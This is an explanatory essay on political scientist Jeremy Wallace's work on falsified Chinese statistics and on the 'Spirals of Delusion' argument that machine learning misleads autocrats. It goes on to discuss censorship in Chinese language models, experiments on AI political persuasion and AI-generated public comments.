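# Jeremy Wallace on How AI Distorts Information and Decisions in Authoritarian States

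## Who is Jeremy Wallace, and what did he find about official numbers in China?

Jeremy Wallace is an American political scientist who studies China, its cities and its official statistics. People who follow debates about artificial intelligence know him mainly for *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 *Foreign Affairs* essay he wrote with fellow political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. The essay argues that machine learning will leave autocrats worse informed, contrary to the common view that AI favors tyranny.

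Wallace earned his doctorate at Stanford, taught at Ohio State University and then, from 2015 to 2024, at Cornell. In July 2024 he moved to the School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) at Johns Hopkins University, where he holds a chair in China studies. He now writes mostly about China's green technology. His website lists a book in progress on the subject, a January 2026 article in *Wired* on the country's renewable energy boom, and essays on solar power, tariffs and climate targets. Many of his posts for his newsletter, China Lab, and for the political science site Good Authority are also about green technology. The 2022 essay is the only piece on AI that he lists on his website. Before writing it, he had spent years studying a narrower question, which was how far anyone, including Beijing, can trust the figures that Chinese officials report.

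Rulers have difficulty learning the truth when citizens are afraid to speak and officials gain by misreporting. Political scientists call this the authoritarian information problem. Part of it is preference falsification, which means publicly saying something other than what one privately believes, usually out of fear. A greengrocer who keeps a party poster in the shop window may love the party or hate it, and nobody can tell which from the poster. The problem matters for machine learning, which uses statistical methods to find patterns in data and then predict or classify. A machine learning system learns these patterns from examples called training data. In a dictatorship, many of the available examples are figures that officials filed or opinions that citizens voiced in public, so it matters how much fear and ambition have distorted them.

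### GDP against electricity

"Juking the stats" is police slang from the television series *The Wire*, in which commanders win promotion by recording robberies as larcenies. In *Juking the Stats*, Wallace (2014) asked whether Chinese officials similarly manipulate figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces.

He had two reasons to expect this. First, when a government publishes figures that show a slump, unhappy citizens learn that others are probably unhappy too, which makes protest more likely. Earlier work had assumed that a ruler could only publish such figures or withhold them, and Wallace added the option of inflating them. Second, Beijing cannot easily audit every province, so it judges provincial leaders partly on reported growth, and the statisticians who report that growth work under those leaders. Elected politicians face similar temptations,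 but a free press is more likely to expose them, and their voters live in the economy that the figures describe, while the officials who judge a Chinese governor live elsewhere.

This is harder to show than to suspect, because anyone who doubts the GDP figure needs another figure to compare it with. Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, had already suggested a few. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2007, Li called GDP figures "man-made" and preferred to judge the province of Liaoning by its electricity consumption, rail cargo and bank loans. He said with a smile that everything else was "for reference only."

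Wallace took up the first of these, electricity. Nearly every modern business uses it, so growth in electricity use closely tracks GDP growth. The electricity figures make few headlines, and officials have less reason to manipulate them, though they still have some. Officials under-reported coal use around 2000, while Beijing was shutting small mines on safety grounds, and the later correction shows up as a jump in the electricity series in 2002.

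He first made the comparison across countries, using data from 1960 to 2008. GDP per person and electricity consumption per person correlate at 0.85 in democracies and 0.71 in dictatorships, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. Dictatorships also report about $4 of GDP for every kilowatt-hour their people consume, compared with less than $2.89 in democracies. Countries can differ in these ways for innocent reasons, such as what they produce or how well they count, and Wallace calls this evidence only suggestive.

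After the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, Chinese electricity production fell, and at the start of 2009 it was 10 percent lower than a year before. Rail traffic and exports also fell, yet reported GDP growth slowed only to 6.8 percent. This was a single episode, so Wallace looked for the same pattern in the provinces, where he could check for it many times.

Each province has a party secretary and a governor. The temptation to polish the figures should be strongest when one of these posts changes hands, and the changes fall in different years in different places, which lets a researcher separate the effect of a turnover from the effect of a good or bad year nationwide. For each province and year, Wallace subtracted electricity growth from GDP growth and estimated, in its fullest form,

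$$(g^{GDP} - g^{elec})_{it} = \beta\,T_{it} + \text{controls} + \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $T_{it}$ is 1 if province $i$ changed its secretary or governor in year $t$, and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for lasting differences between provinces, $\gamma_t$ accounts for events that affected the whole country that year, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining noise. The controls include income per person and industrial growth, because factories use a lot of electricity. If officials report the figures honestly and turnover doesn't affect the real economy, $\beta$ should be near zero.

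| | Annual data | Quarterly data |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 30 provinces, 2000–2009 | 31 provinces, 2001–2008 |
| Observations | 299 | 694 to 703 |
| Electricity measure | Consumption | Production |
| Extra gap in turnover years | 0.90 to 1.02 percentage points | 1.18 to 1.55 percentage points |
| Statistical significance | 10% level in three models, 5% in one | 5% level in two models, 10% in one |

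So the gap widens by roughly a point when leadership changes. An extra 1.5 points would move a middling province from 10 percent growth to 11.5, putting it among the top performers. In a December 2022 interview with The China Project, *How the Chinese Communist Party controls data*, Wallace described this as a subtle game in which officials try to inch ahead of everybody else. Nobody reports 300 percent growth, because everyone would know it was false. He also insisted that China's development since 1978 is "fundamentally real," even if provinces misreported growth in individual years.

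The annual result is fairly weak. It is significant at the 10 percent level, which means that if turnover had no effect, chance would still produce an estimate at least this far from zero up to one time in ten. The quarterly result is stronger, but it relies on electricity production, and Wallace had to adjust for the electricity that provinces trade with one another. It also remains possible that leaders really do stimulate the economy around a turnover, through services or construction that need little power. Wallace checked both sectors and the effect survived. China's 2004 economic census found that provincial growth rates had been about right on average, which counts against Wallace, or at least against any claim of wild exaggeration. Scholars dispute how much of that accuracy was luck, since the provinces had also been missing a fast-growing service sector that was hard to measure.

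Outsiders also cannot tell from the data who manipulates the figures, if anyone does. They see only the date on which a leader changed, not whether the old team or the new one produced that year's figure. In the quarterly data, GDP growth ran 0.48 points behind electricity growth in turnover years and 2.94 points behind in the years just after, which suggests that departing leaders may have inflated growth and their successors reported it more soberly. But Wallace also allows that local bureaucrats might pad the numbers out of respect for the departing boss, or to attract a stronger successor. Throughout, he says only that the pattern is consistent with manipulation.

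### Governing by a few numbers

China's worst case of false reporting came before the GDP contest. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of 1958 to 1962, local officials exaggerated their grain harvests to earn praise from above. The central government believed them and took its normal percentage of the inflated figures to feed the cities, which left farmers with nothing to eat. Together with the campaign's other policies, this caused a famine that killed about thirty million people. Wallace thinks the memory of the famine is one reason later officials have limited how much they lie.

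*Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts* (2022) is Wallace's account of why the same party went on to govern by numbers. The title plays on "seek truth from facts," a slogan that Mao had used and that his successor Deng Xiaoping turned against Maoist utopianism. According to New Books Network's summary of the book, the government adopted the new system to survive the disasters of Mao's ideological rule. The party needed another argument for staying in power, and growth provided one. Under what Wallace calls "limited, quantified vision," Beijing would watch a few outputs, GDP above all, and leave local officials largely free in how they produced them.

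The system worked through targets. Central leaders set a growth target for each province, the province set targets for its cities, and so on down to the counties. Every year officials received a score sheet. These forms seldom become public, but Wallace and his assistants found about 35 in yearbooks and document collections. In the example he gave to The China Project, economic development is worth 15 points out of 100, tax revenue 10 and environmental protection 3, which gave officials a reason to choose a new factory over a clean river. Officials who failed any of a few "veto" targets, such as preventing unrest, lost the promotion however well they scored on the rest.

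Targets of this kind did get results. In her review of *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts*, Thornton (2023) notes that China's economy grew sixteenfold between 1978 and 2008. The book also describes a smaller case, in which Beijing set a ceiling on the number of industrial accidents a province could have in a year. The provincial totals form a bell curve that breaks off at the ceiling, with many provinces just under it and almost none just over it, so someone was plainly adjusting the counts. Yet Wallace says the ceiling also reduced the real number of accidents.

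Falsification was only part of the damage, and perhaps the lesser part. Many officials really did raise GDP, by borrowing and building. In a newspaper column, *The catastrophic success of China's zero-COVID policy*, Wallace (2022) writes that some of them left behind vacant airports, little-used highways and empty buildings on the edge of shrinking cities. The growth figure for such a year could be accurate, but it left out the debt, air pollution and bribes because nobody's promotion depended on those. In 2007 Wen Jiabao, then premier, called the economy "unstable, unbalanced, uncoordinated, and unsustainable."

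Officials tried to repair the system with more numbers. A "green GDP" that would subtract environmental harm from growth failed, but PM2.5, a measure of fine particles in the air, was more successful. The American embassy in Beijing began publishing its own PM2.5 readings, and labeled one "crazy bad" in November 2010 when pollution exceeded the top of the scale. Local officials could not edit these readings, and residents could compare them with the view from their windows. After a run of terrible smog, this combination of foreign data and visible evidence achieved what the internal score sheets had not. The government adopted the measure itself and campaigned against pollution, and Wallace reports much clearer skies by 2018 and 2019.

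Xi Jinping, who took power in 2012, responded more drastically. He told officials in 2013 that they must not reduce development to raising GDP, and that year a provincial party secretary confessed on camera to having cared too much about the speed of growth. Wallace calls what followed a "neopolitical turn": an anticorruption campaign, more decisions made at the center, the party back in every part of life, and power concentrated in Xi's hands. He interprets it as an attempt to fix problems the old system had hidden, and also to give a regime that had justified its rule by growth another justification as growth slowed. Beijing still governed by numbers, though. It kept growth targets, and in 2020 it settled on a new figure.

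### One number: zero

A reporting failure delayed China's response to COVID-19. According to *Zeroing out on zero-COVID*, the earliest known Wuhan case dates from 1 December 2019 and Chinese scientists recognized the danger soon afterward, but the authorities did not isolate the city until 23 January because local governments fear sending bad news to Beijing. China had built a system to send this kind of news upward after the SARS epidemic of the early 2000s, but Wallace told The China Project that Wuhan's leaders stifled it, in part to protect their local party congresses.

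Beijing answered with a clear target of zero cases. For two years the policy slowed the virus and saved hundreds of thousands of lives, as *Zeroing out on zero-COVID* acknowledges, though it was critical of the policy by 2022. As more contagious variants arrived, the policy became more disruptive and expensive. Kellogg Insight's *China Is Caught in a COVID-19 Trap of Its Own Making* describes the month-long lockdown of Xi'an, a city of 13 million, where people struggled to get food and patients with other illnesses went without care. *China's Zero-Covid*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, estimates that when Shanghai reopened in 2022, 133 million people in roughly 16 other cities were still under some form of lockdown, and that mass testing may have been costing 1.5 percent of GDP or more.

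Wallace saw zero-COVID as a faster repeat of what had happened with GDP. Officials whom Beijing judged on case numbers separated parents from children and confined people who were running out of food, because those harms didn't count in their evaluations. They also reported a suspiciously low death count. The policy's early success made matters worse, because the party had advertised it as proof that its system was better than democracy. In May 2022, Wallace wrote that leaders probably knew by then that they should change course, but that none felt safe enough to try.

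Ignorance was only part of the problem in 2022. The government could see the lockdowns and the collapsing April economic figures, but it kept its policy in place until December, after protests in which some of the crowd called for Xi to go. When it reversed course, testing declined and official case counts dropped, just as Wallace's acquaintances were hearing from friends and relatives in Beijing that everyone was sick. Wallace admitted that the scale of the denial surprised him, because he had expected subtler lying.

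### Did Beijing choose not to see?

Reviewers liked the book, and their objections are mostly about how far its argument reaches. Thornton, a China scholar at Oxford, makes the sharpest one. Wallace argues that the central government could have monitored localities more closely but deliberately chose not to, because this let local officials experiment and spared the leadership from defending openly capitalist policies to the party's old guard. Thornton does not see what evidence supports this. She thinks it equally plausible that Deng's government lacked the means to monitor its agents, and that the state watched them better as it grew richer.

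Whether better tools, including computers, would help Beijing depends on who is right. They should help if Beijing lacked the means to see what was happening, but they may help very little if it preferred not to look or if its officials have reasons to corrupt whatever tools it uses. The electricity study does not show which explanation is correct.

Yan (2023), reviewing the book for *The China Quarterly*, doubts that the story is specific to China. He cites the historian Arunabh Ghosh, who places the early People's Republic within a worldwide postwar trend of governing through statistics. Yan adds that rule by numbers is far from obsolete under Xi. Kerry Ratigan, in a warmer review for *Pacific Affairs*, credits Wallace with proving that provinces falsify more in turnover years, which is stronger than his own wording. She wants more about how quotas were used for repression, such as the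 Mao-era rule that work units identify 5 percent of their people as "anti-rightists," and she asks how a government might get its officials to report accurately.

One school of China scholars would reply that Beijing already has ways to learn what is happening. On the "adaptive governance" view, which Thornton sets against Wallace's, the party center closely follows local experiments, spreads the ones that work and learns from the failures. It also has sources other than score sheets. Farrell, Newman and Wallace themselves note that authoritarian governments have long used domestic intelligence, citizens' petitions and secret opinion surveys to find out what people think. Some scholars add that local protests can alert the center to officials who are behaving badly. Li Keqiang's three figures are another example, because they gave a senior leader who knew that GDP was doctored a way around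 it.

Wallace gave part of an answer in 2014. Monitors who work under a local leader are unwilling to report what they know, and outside monitors are willing to report but struggle to get independent information. Protests give rulers information but also endanger them, as in Tunisia and Egypt in 2011. Wuhan is harder to dismiss, because the central government had built a special channel for one kind of bad news and local officials blocked it when that news came. To Wallace, Li's smile suggests that the leadership understood the problem but could not do much about it. Leaders can know that provinces exaggerate without knowing which ones do, or by how much.

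Wallace's later work, however, partly supports the rival view. With Jiang Junyan, a political scientist at Columbia, he found that local leaders with personal ties to their superiors falsify less than others. These leaders have a decent chance of promotion anyway, so they have less reason to risk lying. The GDP figure was thus one of several channels of information, and a ruler who used them together would have known more than the published statistics suggest, though this research cannot establish how much more.

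Technology might add another channel of information. In the December 2022 interview, the host, Chris Marquis, asked Wallace whether AI would bring official data closer to the truth or widen the gap. Wallace, speaking for himself after the essay with Farrell and Newman had appeared, described effects in both directions. Satellites can photograph containers at a port or crops in a field, and people can train computers to read the pictures, which makes some lies harder to tell. But technology has also helped Xi's government silence the press and individual citizens, which cuts off other sources of honest news. "I don't know which is the dominant and which is the minor factor," he told The China Project.

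## How does "Spirals of Delusion" say machine learning misleads autocrats?

Wallace had given a less cautious answer a few months before that interview, in *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022), an essay in the September/October issue of *Foreign Affairs*. It argues that the more an authoritarian government relies on machine learning, the more the technology will return the government's own prejudices to it as apparent facts.

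"Spirals of Delusion" starts from the premise that governments resemble learning algorithms, because both act, observe the results and adjust. This creates a feedback loop, in which the results of one decision become the information for the next. In machine learning, engineers steer the loop with an objective function, the score they build the system to raise. YouTube wants people to keep watching, so its objective function rewards engagement. The algorithm predicts which video will hold a viewer's attention, checks whether it did, and adjusts its next prediction.

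Governments look for signs that their policies worked. Autocrats who silence complaints lose many of those signs, and machine learning seems to offer a way to learn what people think without letting them vote or argue in public.

The essay's account of bad data draws most heavily on Wallace. It uses his phrase "limited quantified vision" for Beijing's reliance on GDP, and it returns to Wuhan and zero-COVID. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) also refers readers to Wallace's book on why authoritarian systems struggle to produce good data.

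The other half of the argument is about self-reinforcing bias, in which an error shapes decisions whose results then appear to confirm it. Farrell (2019) had made this argument alone three years earlier, in *Seeing Like a Finite State Machine*. He suspected that mass surveillance and machine learning would worsen each other's weaknesses, whereas many people in Washington expected them to make China's government supremely efficient. He admitted that his conjecture treated the state as a single actor and ignored conflict between the center and the periphery. Wallace had studied that relationship for years, and the joint essay includes local officials who corrupt the data before it reaches any algorithm.

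Farrell later called the essay's statements "plausibility claims" and welcomed a statistical test by the political scientist Eddie Yang as firmer evidence. He added that his own motive for writing was irritation with Yuval Noah Harari's claim that AI favors tyranny.

### How a prejudice becomes a finding

Suppose a ruler believes that an ethnic minority is disloyal and orders a system to identify future dissidents. Officials choose the objective function, and they may reward the system for naming people whom the police later arrest. They train it on past arrests, which include many members of the minority because the police have watched that minority most closely. When officials interpret the results, high scores among the minority seem to prove its disloyalty, and low scores elsewhere look like contentment, although people there may only be keeping quiet. The police act on the scores, and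 the new arrests become training data for the next version.

The ruler's belief has now come back to him, and it looks more respectable than it did at the start because a computer calculated it. Farrell and colleagues quote the technologist Maciej Ceglowski, who calls machine learning "money laundering for bias."

Democracies also build biased systems, but the people they harm can protest, with some chance of redress. In an autocracy, people who protest risk prison, and no free press or legal opposition takes up their case. The officials who run the system also share its biases, so the leader may never learn that the system needs correcting.

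### When does the error grow?

The essay borrows a policing example from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who pointed out that if police go where arrests are high, they will make more arrests there. Invented numbers help show when this kind of error grows and when it only persists.

Imagine that districts A and B have exactly the same amount of crime, but the police start with 60 patrols in A and 40 in B. Each patrol makes the same number of arrests, so recorded arrests also split 60:40. Let $r_t$ be the ratio of patrols in A to patrols in B in round $t$, and suppose that planners set the next round's patrols according to arrests raised to the power $k$. Then

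$$r_{t+1} = r_t^{\,k}$$

If patrols follow arrests in proportion, $k$ is 1. If they follow the square of arrests, $k$ is 2.

| | Patrols follow arrests | Patrols follow the square of arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60:40 | 60:40 |
| Round 1 | 60:40 | 69:31 |
| Round 2 | 60:40 | 84:16 |
| Round 3 | 60:40 | 96:4 |

Under the proportional rule, the error stays the same size, and each year's arrests appear to justify that year's patrols. The error spirals only if planners overreact to their data. Nobody literally squares arrest counts, but a police chief who sends a disproportionate number of officers to the "worst" district does something similar. Farrell and colleagues don't specify how strongly governments respond to what their systems find, so they give better reasons to expect errors to last than to grow.

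In this illustration, an analyst can correct the problem simply by dividing arrests by patrols, which gives the same rate in both districts. But the analyst needs both sets of figures and a boss who wants to hear the result.

In a comment on Farrell's 2019 post, a reader named Ben raised a different doubt. "Bias" can mean a factual mistake or an accurate pattern that is unjust. If a persecuted group really does produce more dissidents, a system that represses it even more harshly is cruel, but Ben asked why an autocrat would feel threatened by that. By this reasoning, the loop misleads rulers only where it gets the facts wrong, as when planners leave district B almost unwatched. The 2022 essay also predicts that such policies will cause resentment and eventually unrest. That may be right, but repression could cause unrest even if the ruler had perfect data.

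### Complaints, fake citizens and poverty figures

Governments can also use machine learning to find and delete complaints on social media. A 2013 study speculated that China was slow to remove such complaints because its leaders learned from them. Farrell and colleagues, who cite the study, expect this tolerance to fade as Beijing puts more weight on social harmony and on protecting senior officials. Leaders will then lose an early warning that a policy is failing. Even if the state keeps private copies of the complaints it deletes, it will miss the ones people stop writing once they notice that complaints disappear.

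State disinformation creates a similar problem. When a government fills public debate with fake opinions, its opponents find it harder to organize, but the government also finds it harder to tell what the public believes. Language models make this easier to do because they can write thousands of different comments in convincing voices. "Spirals of Delusion" warns that leaders could end up "getting high on their own supply" and think that citizens accept policies they hate. A well-organized state could keep track of its own fakes, though this gets difficult if many agencies produce them.

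The essay's best-documented Chinese case is the campaign against rural poverty, which Xi Jinping presented as a victory for big data and AI. He later acknowledged that some officials had pushed people out of their rural homes and into city apartments to improve the poverty statistics. Some of those people became poor again, and Xi questioned whether "uniform quantitative targets" were the right approach. As with GDP, officials gamed a target, which supports Wallace's half of the argument, but the case doesn't show an algorithm learning a false pattern from its own results. It also shows that some bad news reached Xi.

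"Spirals of Delusion" also discusses social credit, a stranger example for its argument. Western commentators often describe China's social credit institutions, which track whether people and companies behave well, as a perfectly functioning AI surveillance system. Farrell and colleagues follow two experts, Shazeda Ahmed and Karen Hao, who describe something much messier, and they compare it to credit reporting in the United States. This counts against the idea of an all-seeing state. It also weakens their own warning about automation, at least for now, because the government hasn't automated the system.

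### What better models change

Some of the technical premises of "Spirals of Delusion" are out of date. The 2022 essay said that algorithms often fail on unexpected inputs, such as a stop sign with stickers on it, and that success at one task doesn't easily carry over to another. Netflix's model of its viewers, for example, would be of little use to Amazon. The second claim no longer holds for general-purpose models, such as the foundation models that Pan and Xu study in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). Developers train these models on huge amounts of internet data and can adapt them to many tasks.

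China's government now plans to use this flexibility. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) list 13 government uses for large models, including drafting documents, predicting natural disasters and helping with law enforcement. Under the guidelines, departments should adopt existing products for general uses but may train models further on their own data for specialized ones.

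The parts of the argument that depend on error-prone software are now weaker. A more capable model will misclassify fewer posts. It could also compare provincial GDP with electricity use, as Wallace did in 2014, and flag provinces whose figures look suspicious. But a better model doesn't always help the ruler, since one that recognizes complaints more reliably will also delete more of them.

The rest of the mechanism depends on people. A better model does not make frightened citizens candid. Officials still decide what the model should maximize and which figures to give it, and someone still has to report unwelcome results to superiors. If Beijing began checking GDP against electricity use, officials would have a new reason to falsify the electricity figures.

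Rulers can fall into this kind of trap without AI. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* models this formally. Repression lowers the immediate threat to a dictator but raises what he stands to lose later. He therefore picks subordinates more for loyalty and less for competence, which makes a disastrous decision more likely. On this view, machine learning could speed up or disguise a spiral that had already begun.

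False reporting continues in China. According to the South China Morning Post's *China’s anti-graft watchdog calls out local governments for ‘diseases’ of bogus businesses* (2024), quotas for new business registrations led local officials to inflate their figures, with examples from Shanxi province in 2022 and 2023. The watchdog, the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, later criticized localities in Shandong province for using false data to compete over project launches. Central authorities uncovered both cases by investigating, but officials keep falsifying data as targets change, and any model that learns from local reports will learn from the false ones too.

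### Language models in government offices

Chinese officials took up language models quickly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. By early February, Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, had installed R1 on its own systems to assist more than 20,000 civil servants (China Daily, 2025). The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025) describes the party chief of Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, urging senior officials to use such models for "decision-making, analysis and problem-solving." Thome's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (2025) cites a Chinese think tank's count of at least 72 local governments that had deployed DeepSeek by late March.

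Most of this early use was routine. Thome found it limited to customer and business services in the short term. That March, the Xiamen City Data Administration published 110 government tasks for which it invited AI companies to offer products. Most are unlikely to mislead leaders in Beijing, since they involve work such as catching errors in paperwork or helping teachers grade assignments, but some district-level proposals concern mass surveillance or predictive policing.

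The 2025 guidelines go further by including policy assessment among their 13 uses. A model analyzes public feedback, market reactions, economic indicators and social satisfaction to judge whether a policy has met its goals. This is very close to what Farrell and colleagues warned about. If people are afraid to criticize the policy, the model will count their caution as approval unless someone supplies other evidence.

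The Cyberspace Administration of China recognizes some of the risks. In the guidelines, it tells departments to keep AI in a supporting role, trace the sources of their data, and use human reviewers or several models to catch "hallucinations," which are false statements that a model makes up. These checks are better suited to catching a model's inventions than a false figure that a county supplied, because the figure comes from an official document and every model may repeat it.

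A case from Henan shows how a model can add new falsehoods. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Undermines Public Opinion Reports in Henan* (2026), the provincial committee of the China Democratic League, one of the small parties that the Communist Party permits, found AI-fabricated cases and data in several public opinion reports that people had submitted without checking. These reports are meant to convey citizens' concerns to the government, so the fabrications contaminated one of the channels that an autocracy uses in place of free debate. The cause seems to have been carelessness rather than a ruler's ideology, and the League tightened its reviews after finding the problem.

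Officials may also buy technology mainly to impress their superiors. The notice that criticized Shandong also describes a housing department in Inner Mongolia that spent 12 million yuan on six information systems. The department stopped using some after they were completed and never got others working properly. The guidelines call this habit "digital formalism" and warn against it. If much of the new AI ends up unused or faulty, it will waste money but have little chance to mislead anyone.

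### Censorship inside the models

Farrell and colleagues wrote about censors who use machine learning to remove what citizens say. Since then, censorship has extended to the answers AI models give. Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values," and companies must register public-facing services with the government. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports 611 registered services by November 2025.

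To measure the effect, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 percent. The five American models refused less than 3 percent of the time. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models whose accuracy they measured. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology.

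Some of this could come from training data, since decades of censorship have removed most discussion of protests from the Chinese internet. If data were the whole explanation, the same model should refuse far less in English. Refusals did fall, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The two groups of models also had much closer refusal rates on 30 less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu think regulation is probably an important cause, but their comparison can't prove it.

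Models from outside China also have political gaps. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia, and found refusals or selective omissions in all groups, mostly tailored to each provider's home audience. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers closer to Beijing's position in Chinese than in English. An official who switched to a foreign model would therefore avoid only part of the problem.

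The research closest to the 2022 essay's concern about complaints is *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026). They gave ten models requests that differed only in a few political details. Chinese models refused requests about China more often than requests about a foreign or fictional place. They also refused more often when the request would help people organize, even peacefully and in support of the government. This matches earlier scholars' finding that Chinese censors cared more about collective action than about criticism.

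But the models also refused some requests that criticized the government and had no potential to organize anyone. Liu and colleagues suggest that this reflects developers' incentives. The state benefits from hearing some complaints, but a company gains nothing by allowing them and risks punishment if it allows too much, so it errs on the side of refusing. If they are right, some of the tolerance for criticism that once kept Beijing informed is disappearing as private firms turn political rules into software.

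None of these researchers tested the versions that officials use, and a government could ask for a less restricted one. Installing a model locally would not by itself remove the censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Naseh and colleagues in which R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to other models trained on its outputs. This suggests that much of the censorship is in the model, not just in DeepSeek's online service.

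The 2025 guidelines also limit general government uses to registered models, call for rules on which questions a model should refuse, and recommend that news media, which in China answer to the party, help vet the training data. They tell county governments to use the same models as the governments above them. If a county official asks such a model why residents are angry, and a provincial official asks it to check the county's report, both could get the same evasive answer.

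## What does the essay say about democracies, and what does it advise?

A democratic government that gets a misleading answer from its software has other ways to learn that something is wrong. Voters can remove the government, journalists can investigate it, opposition parties can publicize its mistakes, and people can protest without going to prison. Farrell and colleagues call this feedback, and they think it gives democracies an advantage in dealing with AI. Wallace's own research is about China, so these views on democracy come from the joint essay.

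The essay claims only that people in democracies can openly point out a mistake and organize until somebody fixes it. It acknowledges that democratic feedback is flawed. Voters may know little about policy, and they punish governments for things that no government controls. Politicians misread the public, the opposition has reasons to exaggerate, and some news outlets would rather entertain people than inform them. Campaigns cost money, and officials make some of the real decisions in private.

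The essay gives the example of an Amazon recruiting system that was trained on résumés human recruiters had evaluated. The system learned the recruiters' biases and discriminated against women. Farrell and colleagues write that when people in a democracy see that such software is biased against their group, they can protest and seek redress "with some chance of success," which people in an autocracy rarely have.

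The word "sees" is the weak point in this contrast, because a rejected applicant knows only that she didn't get the job. To show that the software is biased, someone has to compare its scores for many applicants, and the employer holds those scores. Democracies allow reporters, courts and regulators to seek such records, but they don't guarantee that anyone will.

### Can algorithms change political beliefs?

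Farrell and colleagues discuss two dangers to democratic feedback, polarization and mass-produced disinformation, and worry more about disinformation. They question the usual account of polarization, in which YouTube's algorithm keeps people watching by offering ever more shocking videos until they believe conspiracy theories. They accept that algorithms can guide people toward radical content, as leaks from inside Facebook suggest. But in research they cite, people who searched for extreme videos got more of them, while people with no such interest were unlikely to follow the recommendations.

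They are equally skeptical about Cambridge Analytica, the British consulting firm that supposedly won the 2016 American election for Donald Trump with a secret psychological technique. The technique turned out to be ordinary personality surveys, which are of limited use. Algorithms are not very good at getting people to buy one product instead of a nearly identical one, so the essay infers that they are probably much worse at changing people's politics.

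That inference is weaker now that people can argue with a language model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults. They instructed 19 models to argue for positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, people who talked with a model told only to be persuasive moved 8.3 points toward its position. When the researchers told the model to use facts and evidence, the effect rose to 10.6 points. These figures are average shifts on the scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

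The conversations lasted only nine minutes on average, yet when the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained. The chatbots' claims were not always true. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the accuracy of one model, GPT-4o, fell from roughly 80 percent to 60 percent when the researchers told it to rely on facts.

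One result supports the essay. Tailoring the argument to a person's views and background added only 0.43 points, so the kind of targeting that made Cambridge Analytica famous still looks weak. The models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information quickly.

Conversations with models also affect how people feel about candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported a leading candidate in the American, Canadian or Polish national elections of 2024 and 2025. Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads* reports that the American effect was about four times that of a typical ad. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around ten points. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect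 lasted more than a month.

Because people may change their minds without acting, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed the most opinions did not gain the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathized with the cause.

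All this evidence comes from experiments rather than real campaigns. Both British teams paid people to take part, and outside a survey most people can close the window. Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. The results might therefore understate how persuasive the AI is, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuades people less when they know its intent. The essay's doubts about video recommendations and personality targeting hold up fairly well, but its general claim that machines are bad at changing political beliefs does not.

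Chatbots may also polarize people in a way the essay did not consider. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the chatbot Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. If companies train each model on its own users' feedback, the models could diverge and attract even more one-sided audiences.

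To test the training step, Törnberg and colleagues trained one model in each identical pair on simulated feedback from a 90 percent Democratic audience and the other on simulated feedback from a 90 percent Republican audience. The paired models then disagreed on 12 to 41 percent of new survey questions that divide the parties. In a smaller test, pooling feedback from everyone cut the disagreement from 32 percent to 4 percent. The 90 percent audiences were deliberately extreme, and nobody has yet observed the whole cycle among real users.

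### Twenty thousand emails

Governments often invite the public to comment online before they adopt a rule. Farrell and colleagues considered these comment systems "almost certainly doomed" because the systems barely check whether a commenter is a real person. Contractors for large telecommunications companies had already used stolen email addresses to flood the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) with bogus comments against net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. That fraud was easy to spot because tens of thousands of the comments were nearly identical. Farrell and colleagues predicted that someone would soon be able to ask a language model for 20,000 different comments in the style of swing voters.

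A 2025 case in Southern California looks similar. The region's air quality agency proposed fees on gas furnaces and water heaters, and it received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, although its agenda items usually get fewer than ten comments. In June the board rejected the rules 7 to 5. According to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology, the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform." The agency asked some of the supposed senders whether they had written them. Five replied, and three said they knew nothing about the emails.

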